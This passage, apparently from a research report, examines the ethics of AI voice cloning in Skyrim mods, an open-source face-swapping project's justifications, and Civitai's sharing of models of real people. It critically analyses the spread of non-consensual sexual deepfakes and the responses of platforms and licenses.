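Under this policy, only people who were unlikely to come across a cloned voice could report it. Adult mods were visible only to users with an account, and authors could block the tag that marked a mod as AI-generated. An actor might have had to install mods one at a time to find out what was in them. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, although here some authors also hid their work by blocking the tag.

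### The dispute of July 2023

The evidence on the dispute comes from press reports, forum threads and posts by the people involved. Kotaku's *The Skyrim Modding Community Has Its Own Deepfake Porn Controversy* found dozens of recent mods that cloned the voices of existing characters, almost all of them women, for sexual scenes. Many included or linked to mods that changed the characters' bodies as well. The reporter thought the voices sounded wooden. A Skyrim modder known as Robbie had reported mods to the site without result. He then compiled a list of such mods and the actors they imitated, and posted it where the actors would see it.

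The actors objected almost unanimously. Jennifer Hale, known for the Mass Effect games, wrote that nobody could use her voice without written permission, including with AI. Abbey Veffer, who works on an online game in the same series as Skyrim, said she did not consent and never would. April Stewart, one of the Skyrim actors on the list, thanked Robbie and said it had helped when she contacted her agent and asked for the mods' removal. PC Gamer's *Anger from voice actors as NSFW mods use AI deepfakes* collected these statements and one from the National Association of Voice Actors, which said actors had no legal means of fighting the clones and asked Bethesda, Skyrim's developer, to help.

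Nexus Mods removed mods when actors contacted it, according to Robbie. The association's president, Tim Friedlander, sent the site a list of suspect mods, and Ubisoft had it take down a Skyrim mod that imitated a character from its Assassin's Creed series, according to Axios' *AI manipulation of Assassin's Creed character's voice stokes actors' concerns* (2023). ElevenLabs told Kotaku that users had to confirm they had permission to clone a voice, and that it could trace a recording to an account and ban the user. It pointed out that open-source tools offered no such control.

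Some mod authors had expected objections. On the page for one pornographic mod, its creator professed respect for the actors and offered to take down the voiced version if they got in touch. A Fallout: New Vegas modder made a similar promise in *NexusMods and AI-Generated Content* and warmly thanked the cast. Neither modder mentioned asking the actors first. Modders treated silence from one another as a refusal, but these two treated an actor's silence as consent, even though the actor probably did not know the mod existed.

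### What modders argued

Much of the argument under Nexus Mods' announcement was about whether AI output was art or plagiarism, and whether it was any good. Supporters said that hobbyists could not afford actors and that cloned voices would end the awkward silences in mods with new dialogue. Opponents called it lazy and wanted compulsory labels. One commenter thought the site should remove pornography made from someone's likeness but hoped it would keep clones used to tell new stories. That policy would have helped actors in the worst cases, but modders still would not have had to ask them before cloning their voices.

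After Robbie's list appeared, defenders on Reddit asked why nobody had been outraged when modders spliced recorded lines into explicit scenes. Others objected that he was sending a mob to another website, and moderators eventually locked the thread. The splicing argument has some force, since an actor may find a spliced scene just as degrading, but it could equally be a reason to restrict splicing. Using it as a defense treats past practice as a precedent, much as NASA treated the first O-ring damage.

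In April 2024, LadyFrey reopened the debate over AI voice mods on the Nexus Mods forum with the post *AI voice mods are unethical*. LadyFrey quoted Amelia Tyler, the narrator of Baldur's Gate 3, who had come across a stream in which a copy of her voice read pornography about rape. LadyFrey proposed allowing only voices whose owners had agreed to join a voice bank, and noted that the site already banned racist and homophobic mods.

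A user called showler replied that the site had always hosted imitations and spliced dialogue, and that a ban on AI voices would be "banning a tool, not the result." That is a fair objection to a ban on all AI speech, which would also apply to modders who cloned their own voices, but it does not answer LadyFrey's narrower proposal, which was based on consent. Another user had "a lot less of a problem" with clones in free mods. This comes close to what Sykes and Matza call denial of injury, because it treats lost income as the only harm an actor can suffer.

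Robbie told PC Gamer that modders had had the chance to police themselves but had cheered the mods on for their own amusement. He thought they had failed a standard they should have held themselves to. The posted rules suggest that most modders had never applied that standard to their treatment of actors. This is less clear for some of the mod authors, whose promises to remove the clones show that they knew an actor might reasonably object.

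### The site's rules and the law since 2023

Bethesda set a stricter rule for its own platform. In December 2023 it barred generative AI from mods on Skyrim's new Creations service, according to GamesRadar+'s *Skyrim's controversial new paid modding platform gets one thing right*. Modders could still post cloned voices elsewhere.

Nexus Mods has changed its rules mostly under legal pressure or to help users filter what they see. Its July 2025 announcement, *The Law and Adult Content*, explained that British and European law required the site to add age checks and more detailed tags for adult material. It did not mention cloned voices. In July 2026 the site replaced its single AI tag with three, for AI-generated content, AI-made promotional images and limited AI assistance. PC Gamer's *Nexus Mods finally tightens the screws on AI* reports that modders who hide their use of AI now risk action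 from moderators. These changes should make cloned voices easier to find, but a correctly labeled clone can stay up until an actor or rights holder objects.

Nexus Mods has chosen to be stricter in other cases. 404 Media's *Nexus Mods says good riddance to bigoted Starfield mods* reports that the site removed a mod that deleted the pronoun option from the space game Starfield, and said it was within its rights not to host such material. For its 25th anniversary event in August and September 2026, Nexus Mods banned generative AI from every entry, in honor of "human ingenuity."

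Other modding communities also reject AI in general. *Democratizing Game Modding with GenAI* (2025), which presents an AI tool for making characters in the farming game Stardew Valley, reports that the team could not recruit participants on the game's main Reddit forum because its moderators did not allow posts centered on AI. A general ban like this does protect actors from AI clones, but it does not cover splicing, and it also excludes a modder who uses a consenting friend's voice.

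The actors' legal position is still uncertain. In the 2024 forum thread, one user cited a California statute against the unauthorized use of a person's voice. Another replied that the site would remove a mod on request, so a lawsuit would be wasteful. The statute mainly concerns products and advertising, so it does not clearly apply to a free mod.

Two actors, Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have sued the AI company Lovo, alleging that it cloned and sold their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed much of the case but let claims under state law continue. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, discusses the suit along with a new union agreement that lets actors license AI replicas of their voices to major game studios. Neither does much about modders, because Lovo is a business with customers and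 revenue, and the agreement binds only the companies that sign it, not anonymous hobbyists.

Even when a complaint gets a mod removed, the copies that players have downloaded remain. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) argues more broadly that once a voice actor has shared a recording, others can keep reusing it for new purposes.

### Cheating tools and the players they affect

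Gamers have been much quicker to condemn software that harms other players. In 2021, Activision, the publisher of the Call of Duty shooting games, had a developer withdraw a cheating tool that used computer vision to find opponents on the screen and aim at them automatically. The developer agreed to stop, but pointed out that similar technology could let people control a game through a webcam without using their limbs.

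A webcam control for disabled players is a plausible use, and it relies on the same basic technique of turning a picture into game controls. But the developer had advertised automatic aiming. A webcam control does not need to find and shoot opponents, so someone could build it without releasing the cheat.

Research on modders in general suggests that players judge them by how their mods affect play. According to Tampere University's summary, Curtis, Oxburgh and Briggs studied Reddit discussions of modders and found that some commenters defended them for improving games that companies had sold in a poor state. Players of Grand Theft Auto Online, who share their game with strangers, viewed modders more negatively because other people's mods interfered with their play. Nexus Mods similarly prohibits files that may disrupt a persistent multiplayer game.

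A player who loses to a cheat usually notices, belongs to the same forums as the people who make mods, and can complain there, while a voice actor may never hear the clone. Friedlander tried to address this in 2023 by telling Game Developer that modders already respected other mod authors and asking them to extend the same respect to actors. Under the site's rules, a modder must still ask another modder before reusing a file, but an actor has to find the clone and ask for its removal.

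## A face-swapping project and the reasons its developers gave

Skyrim modders had almost no rules about cloning an actor's voice, but the volunteers who built one open-source face-swapping program published a rule against making pornography of people without their consent. Their license, however, lets anyone use the program for anything. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven members of the project about the ethics of their work and recorded the members' reasons in unusual detail.

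### The project and the study

The software descends from code that an anonymous user posted in a deepfakes forum that Reddit later banned. The project's first leader copied the code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and licensed it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run, copy and change a program but requires people who publish a modified version to grant others the same rights. No company backed the project, though it accepted donations.

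The leaders wrote on the GitHub page that they published the software in the hope that people would use it to learn about AI, comment on politics and make art. They also said they would not support illegal, unethical or non-consensual uses. The page linked to a message board and a chat server for technical help, where more than 500 people were often online at once. Both had a "Safe For Work" rule, and users of the chat server faced an immediate ban for even discussing sexual content.

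The researchers wanted an extreme case, in which developers could hardly avoid ethical questions. They cite Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), which classified 96 percent of online deepfakes as non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. They approached this project because its public statement suggested its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. The project's members had probably thought about misuse more than most developers of such software, so the study is a poor guide to rival projects that openly welcomed pornography.

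One of the leaders posted the invitation to take part. All eleven people who completed an interview were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They included developers, testers, moderators, and people who used the software as a hobby or for a living. Their median experience was seven years of programming and two years with the project. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two people answered by text chat.

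David Gray Widder, the lead author, wrote a memo after each interview and discussed emerging patterns with his colleagues every week. He then labeled the transcripts by theme, and relabeled all of them when new themes appeared. The researchers also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub. Interviews analyzed this way are good for finding out what reasons people give, but eleven are too few to show how common each reason is. Members who answered a leader's invitation may also have been the ones most comfortable with the project's rules. Besides their caution about self-reports, the researchers warn that open-source communities differ too much for the findings to apply to all of them. They leave it to later work to study how the near absence of women affects the choices developers think they have. The interviews are evidence about one community shortly before the paper appeared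 in 2022.

### Freedom 0 and the license

Freedom 0 shaped how members saw their other options. Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, gives its best-known defense in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He objects to developers having power over what users do, though he does not think every use of a program is acceptable and notes that users must still obey the law. Someone could use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but few people would want pen makers to control what their customers write. He doubts that a license could stop torture, because the states that would have to enforce it often condone torture.

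The GNU Project's *Essays and Articles* dates this essay to 2012, before face-swapping software was widely available, and Stallman's examples are general tools such as text editors and operating systems. A face-swapping program does one thing, so its developers can predict much more easily how people will misuse it. Stallman also concedes that developers can choose not to write features that lend themselves to activities they oppose. He would not want a program to block its users, but the project's leaders could have kept to Freedom 0 and still asked, before each improvement, whether it would mainly help people make pornography.

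Members also gave a legal version of the argument, which was that code under the GPL stays under the GPL. One said, "There is no takesies-backsies." Widder and colleagues agree that the leaders could not have changed the license without the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But one leader who lamented his lack of control had helped choose the license, and he did not describe this as a decision he had made. Members also valued the license for practical reasons. One said that closing the code would "kill the project" because it would lose free help and ideas.

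The GPL allows developers to build a safeguard into the program. The leaders had discussed a filter to refuse pornographic images and a watermark to identify videos as fake. Many members saw no point, since anyone could edit the code to remove either one. Some also felt that forcing restrictions on people would invade their computers. One leader made the better objection that a filter could make things worse, because users would move to a fork without it, and that fork would also lack the project's ethical rules and moderators.

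One participant disagreed, saying that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly just want the result and aren't interested in how the software works. He thought restrictions would stop many of them, though very good programmers could remove the restrictions. In an interview with the Open Source Initiative, Widder called such a restriction a "speed bump" and argued that preventing even a tenth of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women it spared.

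The leader's prediction about forks would come true only if someone maintained an unfiltered version and unskilled users found it. Nobody had tried this at the project, and the researchers list the durability of such restrictions as a question for future study. Losing moderation also seems less harmful than the leader suggested, because moderators could act only against people who revealed what they were doing.

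### Someone else would build it

Many members thought that deepfake software would keep improving whatever they did. The original code was already widely available, and several other groups were working on similar programs that people could use if this project deleted everything. A leader said that someone who had probably used the software to try to influence an election would otherwise have used another app. Members also expected a ban to backfire. One recalled that GitHub's removal of a program used by music pirates had led people to spread many more copies of it.

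This argument is about how much difference one project makes, which people who debate the release of language models call marginal risk. It is persuasive when a close substitute exists and is just as easy to use. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that development would stop altogether only if many volunteers, companies and governments that don't coordinate with one another all agreed to stop.

However, members said that stopping would "delay" the technology, and a delay can spare people harm. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Widder replied that open-source projects are usually short of labor, so a developer who leaves can slow one down. Members of each rival project could also justify continuing by pointing to the others, and then none of them would stop.

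The argument is also hard to reconcile with what members said they were proud of. A leader wanted to make an impenetrable area of computer science as accessible as possible. Another participant was thrilled that ordinary people could get results close to those of professionals. If the project did open the technique to people who could not otherwise have used it, some of them probably misused it, so the developers can't fairly take credit for helping artists while assuming that all the abusers would have managed without them.

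### Only a tool

Members often compared the software to paint or to Photoshop. They argued that nobody blames a paint company for an offensive painting, and that the same should apply to a program that artists and satirists also use. The developers did not choose the faces or make the videos, and most people would agree that whoever makes an abusive video is mainly responsible for it.

But a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. Widder said in the interview that you can throw a gun like a Frisbee, or kill someone with a Frisbee, but neither object is well suited to that use. Even a member who compared face swapping to Photoshop granted that face swapping was more powerful and could do more harm. He concluded that its use should be left to each user's conscience, which the person in the video cannot rely on.

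Some members also contradicted the idea that design was irrelevant. The software took a lot of manual work to set up, and a minor contributor believed that the leaders had kept it difficult on purpose to discourage people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. If difficulty discourages misuse, the developers influence misuse whenever they make the program easier or harder to use.

### Teaching distrust and relying on poor quality

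Some members believed that more deepfakes would reduce the harm from deepfakes. One leader called this "inoculation," because people who had seen plenty of satirical fakes would learn not to believe everything they saw. Another participant imagined a world in which only a few wealthy experts could use Photoshop. People there would seldom suspect that a photograph was doctored, so an expert could fool them easily.

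This argument is reasonable for fake news, but members also applied it to defamatory pornography, where it is much weaker. A woman whose face appears in a sexual video may be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake. Widder and colleagues cite research in which victims of such videos suffered anxiety, illness and job loss. Distrust is also harmful, as one participant recognized when he said it would be frightening if nobody could trust video evidence. No one in the study offered evidence that exposure to deepfakes had made viewers more careful.

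Other members took comfort in how bad most deepfakes looked. Convincing ones required skill, patience and expensive hardware, and members doubted that many people with bad intentions would make the effort. One participant had put President Biden's face into an old internet joke. He admitted the result was not great and thought no one with a political agenda would work much harder than he had. A leader said poor quality effectively labeled a video as fake.

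This may have been an accurate description of amateur videos at the time, but it did not justify continuing the work, because the leaders were trying to make the results more realistic. It also assumed that people skilled enough to make a convincing fake would have better morals than people who were not. And it conflicted with the inoculation argument, because people cannot learn to distrust convincing fakes by seeing fakes that fool nobody.

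Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source movement, which promotes licenses that forbid harmful uses, responded to the study in a talk titled *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*. In the abstract, Ehmke asks whether the developers' justifications are "comforting fictions." Several resemble what Sykes and Matza called denial of responsibility. But the developers were right that they could not easily change the license or recall the code. Their main mistake was to conclude that, because they could not stop every misuse, they had little reason to make misuse harder.

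### DeepNude and the limits of withdrawal

The developer of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women with one click in a few seconds, did withdraw it. On June 26, 2019, the news site Motherboard reported that an anonymous programmer calling himself Alberto had created the program. He announced the next day that he was shutting it down, according to Cole (2019) in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*.

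The developers wrote that people were too likely to misuse the program and that they did not want to make money that way. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reports that they promised refunds, withdrew permission to use the software and asked people not to share it. But existing copies still worked, and Poynter (2019) reports that the code had already spread across the internet. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quotes a campaign group that wished there were a way to disable every version.

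The developers soon undermined the withdrawal. On July 19 they put DeepNude up for sale on an online marketplace, and an anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for it, according to Deeptrace findings reported by Sophos. GitHub said that month that it would ban copies, but Quartz reported that Deeptrace later found some still on the site and other anonymous developers selling access to a supposedly improved version.

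Members of the face-swapping project could cite DeepNude as evidence that recalling a program achieves little once people have copied it. It is weaker evidence that a developer's decisions make no difference, since the copies existed only because DeepNude's developers had released the program. They had their best chance to prevent the harm before the launch. The program's poor quality didn't offer much protection either. The developers admitted that DeepNude worked only with particular photos and was "not that great," but so many people tried to download it that the website crashed.

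DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* notes that DeepNude did not work on pictures of men. Its developers described its purpose only as entertainment, and withdrawing it deprived hardly anyone of a worthwhile tool. The face-swapping program's leaders had a stronger case for keeping it online, provided they did what they could about the abuse, because withdrawing it would have affected satirists and artists too.

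### Refusing to help

The leaders of the face-swapping project mostly relied on refusing to help anyone making pornography. The software was hard to use, so beginners often needed advice. The leaders also banned people who asked for such help, often after discussing the case privately. They saw no conflict with Freedom 0, because a user's right to run the program does not oblige a volunteer to teach them how.

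The ban also covered consensual pornography. One leader did not object to pornography, but he said he could not tell whether a user wanted help with a video of his wife or of a neighbor's 12-year-old daughter, and he was not willing to spend time investigating. A blanket rule made that unnecessary and was easy for everyone to understand. Some participants did not share the view of consent behind the rule and thought that making a sexual deepfake of someone without permission was acceptable as long as nobody else saw it.

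Researchers and members both thought the policy had some effect. Widder and colleagues write that the leaders' combined efforts were having clear effects, and users told the researchers that the developers were probably doing all they could. But the study did not measure how many people made pornography with the software before or after the rules. A leader identified the main weakness, which was that people using the program for pornography would not tell him. They could describe a technical problem without mentioning the video and get the same help as anyone else.

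Members gave different accounts of why the project had a public statement. One leader said they had all just happened to agree, while another said the statements were a response to outside pressure. After news reports linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord had banned some of its members. The second leader worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct as a condition for removing the login. Both accounts may be true, but the pressure clearly changed what the leaders did.

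Concern for reputation did not always mean concern for victims. One leader said he would not feel particularly bad if someone used the software in a way he opposed, because he was not naive, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Professional deepfake artists also wanted respectability, and many had begun calling their work "synthetic media." Leaders also complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic site and apparently faced no such restrictions. If so, a project that tried to discourage abuse was treated worse than one that promoted it.

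GitHub later moved toward a general rule with *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate dual use and to respond in proportion. In the public discussion of the policy, one developer said he would stop publishing his work and provide it only to "VIP customers." GitHub replied that it hoped he would keep the project open with a few changes. It would expect projects it hosts not to link to sites that promote non-consensual sexual images. The developer's threat shows the risk that such rules may lead developers to circulate software privately, where outsiders cannot inspect it. But the rule asked for much less than closing a project, and it addressed the kind of link that the face-swapping project's leaders had complained about.

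### The crash reports, and harm that open code does not reveal

One leader had evidence of misuse even when users did not admit it, because the crash reports he used to find bugs sometimes showed that people were making pornography. He told the researchers he tried not to read those details because "they're not important for what I'm doing." He conceded that he could arguably ban people as soon as he saw what they were doing. He did not ban them, but he said he could still discourage such uses.

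The project's leader had thought of a possible response, but he routinely fixed the bug instead, which makes this the study's clearest example of the normalization of harm. A ban would not have disabled the user's copy, and a crash report may not have shown whether the person in the video had consented. Still, the project already banned people merely for asking for help with pornography. The leader was more lenient toward someone whose crash report showed they were making it, perhaps because the report was useful to him.

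The episode also shows a limit of open source as a way to hold developers accountable. Widder and colleagues place two kinds of harm at opposite ends of a continuum. Implementation harm comes from faults in code, data or design that developers can fix without changing what the software is for. Use-based harm comes from harmful uses of software that works as intended, so better code will not remove it.

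Open source is good at exposing the first kind, including hidden malicious code, because others can see who added it and remove it. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Widder also gave the example of a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If its training data or code makes it biased, publishing both lets more people discover the problem.

Open source lets outsiders read a program's code, but it doesn't show them who downloaded the program or what they made with it. Even excellent code can be used to make sexual deepfakes, and reading it won't show whether this has happened. The license that lets people inspect the code for faults also lets them run, copy and modify it, which helps misusers obtain the program. One leader got a rare glimpse of actual use from crash reports, but no one outside the project could check how he responded.

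Companies can usually do more about use-based harm when they know their customers. After employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to provide the US military with AI that could improve drone targeting. The decision was politically difficult, but Google knew its customer and had the right to end the contract. Widder and colleagues argue that much advice on ethical AI assumes this sort of control, so it is a poor fit for volunteers who publish their code.

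The two kinds of harm can overlap, since a filter is part of the implementation and also affects how the tool is used. The distinction helps most in judging claims that openness makes a tool safe. Such a claim may be true of bugs and hidden malware but irrelevant to the harm that matters most for face-swapping software.

### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Since about 2018, some developers have tried to address harmful uses of their work through its license. Ethical Source licenses forbid certain uses of software, such as violating human rights. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) do much the same for AI models. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued that companies' ethical guidelines were hard to enforce, while a license could be legally binding. A license would also give developers an option between publishing their work without conditions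 and withholding it. To enforce the license, the owner would have to detect violations and be prepared to go to court.

The licenses spread quickly at first on the hosting site Hugging Face. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found RAIL licenses on 1 percent of licensed models in September 2022 and 24 percent in January 2024. They were most common among models that turn text into images, because Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, used one. The researchers also interviewed four people who had adopted such licenses. A common theme was tension between wanting to release work openly and worrying about how others would use it.

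*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of licensed models with use restrictions had fallen by half by May 2025, to 12.1 percent of almost 650,000. Ordinary open-source licenses covered 61.5 percent. The number of restricted models had still grown, from about 42,000 to nearly 80,000. Some prominent developers had also changed their license terms. Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive license to an open-source one and back again, while the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped use restrictions between its V3 and R1 models.

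Restrictions often disappear when other people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licenses from models into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of transitions from model to project, developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Only 0.4 percent of transitions from models with AI-specific licenses kept a license of that type. Some of those projects may still have complied, since developers can put their own code under a permissive license if they also pass on the model's terms. The figures show how seldom the restrictions remain visible to the next user, but do not measure how many people broke them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift toward permissive terms when developers adapted one another's models.

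Owners have done little to enforce the restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that AI companies had suspended some accounts, but no model's creator had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke such terms. They doubt many claims would succeed, because copyright probably does not protect a model's trained parameters, so it is unclear what the creator has to license. The McDuff group, which favors these licenses, also says tools for detecting violations are severely lacking. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) again noted substantial doubts about acceptable-use policies, the lists of forbidden uses that many developers attach to models. Prohibited uses vary by developer, and enforcement is opaque.

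Stable Diffusion shows that written restrictions can achieve little by themselves. Its license forbade spreading nude deepfakes, and the model came with a filter, according to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023). People still modified openly available image models to make sexual pictures of real people, and some of the altered models circulated on Civitai, a model-sharing site.

The case for the licenses is stronger when the likely misuser is a company. In Widder's article for Stack Overflow, Ehmke told him that large technology companies and their lawyers pay close attention to license terms. Widder agreed from his own experience, but he thought the anonymous users of the face-swapping program might have ignored them. He compared a license to a security measure that makes some attacks less likely without preventing all of them. License terms can also express a community's norms, though the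 face-swapping project's public statement already did that.

Supporters of open source have not agreed on whether to allow such conditions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where participants disagreed over whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. The Open Source Initiative's influential definition of open-source AI still requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose.

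Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses than leave the decision to the companies that write licenses, partly because broad private restrictions can discourage legitimate research. Stallman also wants laws, not software licenses, to deal with crimes such as fraud. Some members of the face-swapping project thought legal bans were naive because determined people would ignore them and development would go underground. But one professional deepfake artist in the study turned down requests for pornography by telling clients that it might be illegal.

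## Image-model sharing on Civitai and the spread of sexual deepfakes

The leaders of the face-swapping project could deter some abusers by refusing to teach them, because beginners struggled with the software. On Civitai, a website where people share image-generating AI models, beginners needed much less help. Once a member built a model that reproduced an actress's face, anyone could download it and start making pictures. Between the site's opening in November 2022 and its ban on models of real people in May 2025, members uploaded tens of thousands of such models, the great majority depicting women.

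### What members shared and what the site rewarded

Most files on Civitai are adapters, small add-ons that let an existing image model produce a new subject or style. One adapter might imitate watercolor, another a cartoon character or a particular person. Hobbyists can train them at home from a modest set of pictures. Anyone who downloads an adapter can make any number of images with it, so uploading one can have much larger consequences than uploading a picture.

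By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put more than $5 million into the company.

Civitai members tagged their models so that others could find them. They could vote for models to appear in online image generators, and they could tip creators in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand. One leaderboard ranked creators of celebrity models.

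In late 2023, Civitai added bounties, which let members offer Buzz for models or pictures they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for depictions of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a depiction of a private person with no significant online presence.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from roughly the first 14 months of the feature. Most were for an adapter, which other people could keep using after the request was filled. Adult requests made up 48 percent of all bounties and had grown to more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. The researchers confirmed 323 requests for images or models of real people, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, but an adapter made for an innocent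 request can reproduce the same face in pornography.

Some of these requests carried a notice that the site allowed only non-sexual images of real people. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the innocent-looking requests but only 58 percent of the explicit ones. In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but new requests kept appearing.

Some members questioned, in the discussion under one bounty, whether the request was ethical. The requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could check this, and the site gave her no way to confirm that she had agreed. This is limited evidence, but it shows that some people on Civitai expected others to have consent.

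### Forty million images

For the largest study of the site, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) gathered records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models that members had published by the end of 2024. All but 9,948 of the models were adapters. The records included dates, usernames, likes, tags and Civitai's age ratings, which run from PG to XXX.

The share of new images on Civitai rated above PG, the level that is safe for all ages, rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This category is broad because it includes PG-13, which Civitai gives to pictures with revealing clothes or mild violence. The site rated images using both automatic classifiers and human review, and Wagner and Cetinic caution that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. That bias could inflate the percentages,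 but it would have to have grown a great deal to explain the whole increase.

The researchers also used software to estimate the age and gender of the figures in a sample of about 40,000 images. It detected roughly six female figures for every male one, with an average estimated age of about 24 for the women and 31 for the men. Because the figures were generated and some were half cartoon, the ratio is more informative than the exact ages.

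Most of this material probably does not depict anyone who exists. 33,804 adapters, or 15.27 percent, were labeled as copies of real people, which is the figure most relevant to deepfakes. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people depicted, and kept a name only if at least two models agreed. This left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among the women. The method could identify only people with a public record, so it would have missed most private individuals.

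### How the content may have become normal

Wagner and Cetinic describe a cycle in which Civitai's rewards and its members' tastes reinforced each other. They cite earlier research showing that sexual images got more engagement on the site than other images, which gave creators who wanted attention a reason to make them. These creators also had a reason to use popular tags such as "female" and "sexy," and some added "female" even to adapters that only changed the artistic style. Newcomers then saw these tags everywhere and copied them. Their account of the tags is partly conjecture, because Civitai does not disclose how tags affect what people see.

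The tools also contributed, because someone who used a popular model without asking for anything sexual could easily get sexual images. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on the site with a single word, "woman" or "man." The women in the resulting images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Most of the ten were derived from the original Stable Diffusion models, which showed the same bias less strongly.

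Part of the bias came from the captions used in training. An adapter learns from pictures paired with captions, and most hobbyists let software write the captions. The researchers could identify the captioning software for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70 percent of those 11,000 had captions in the vocabulary of an anime image board with many sexual terms, so a hobbyist could pass on the board's way of describing women without ever having visited it. About half of the models with readable captions included at least one sexual term, and 5.6 percent included terms that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors.

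This account plausibly explains how sexual images became common, but it explains less well how members came to accept them. The share of such images could have doubled without any member changing their mind, if many people joined to make pornography while people with other interests left. Wagner and Cetinic do not follow individual members. Their records include usernames and dates, so a researcher could check whether people who were members in early 2023 posted more sexual images in 2024, but this would not show what those members thought was right.

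A few comments from 2023 suggest that some members had always expected Civitai to be a site for sexual content. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes reactions to a new filter on such content. One user complained that sexual content had made Civitai unique and that the site was now like any other. Another said it made up 90 percent of the site. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20 percent of the site's content was rated PG-13 or above, but according to a count cited by Wagner and Cetinic, 56 percent of images were rated above PG in October 2023. Maier may have been counting something else, but if he believed his figure, he had badly misjudged how members were using the site.

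### Models made to copy real people

While Wagner and Cetinic studied the whole site, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, focused on models of identifiable people. They first collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that creators had tagged "Celebrity," which together had 14.9 million downloads. This is close to Wagner and Cetinic's total, although those researchers used a label in the site's records rather than creators' tags.

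The researchers looked for signs of sexual intent because download counts do not show what users made, and for ethical reasons they generated no images themselves. Creators had tagged 14.5 percent of the models "sexy" and far fewer "nude," a tag that would have drawn attention to a breach of the site's rules. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women. The people described as celebrities were not all widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

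In total, 2,804 members had uploaded these models. Half had shared only one, but a single member had shared 975. The models had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Bounties brought in a little more, and some creators may have been paid privately, but tips this small can't have been much of an incentive. Most creators seem more likely to have been motivated by recognition from other members or interest in the subject.

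Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of two families of open-weight image models on Civitai and the much larger Hugging Face. They judged by hand, from each version's name and description, whether it was meant to copy a real person's likeness.

| Models examined | Hugging Face: copies of real people | Civitai: copies of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion family | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
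| Newer family, released August 2024 | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

Ninety-six percent of the models that copied real people depicted women. The researchers counted only adapters when they examined Civitai, and they excluded little-used models on both sites, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Comparing the rows is more informative. The newer model family was easier to adapt, and within five months copies of real people made up over a third of the versions examined on Civitai.

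The last part of the study compared the two sites' rules. Civitai strictly prohibited "mature or suggestive" portrayals of real people and declared that everyone had a right to their own likeness. But it applied this rule only to the pictures on display, so a model that could make pornography of an actress was acceptable as long as its sample images showed her clothed. The face-swapping developers had relied on the same separation between a tool and its use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains that this separation is hard to maintain because a model is a tool but can also contain content, such as the likeness of a person in its training pictures.

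None of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted. Civitai enforced some other rules more firmly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models made to produce photorealistic minors. However, the researchers judged models by their names and descriptions, and the captions that Wagner and Cetinic found inside some popular adapters suggest that this check could miss many such models. Civitai was still able to keep out a type of model it had decided not to tolerate, so it chose to accept adapters depicting real women.

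### Payment companies and the ban of 2025

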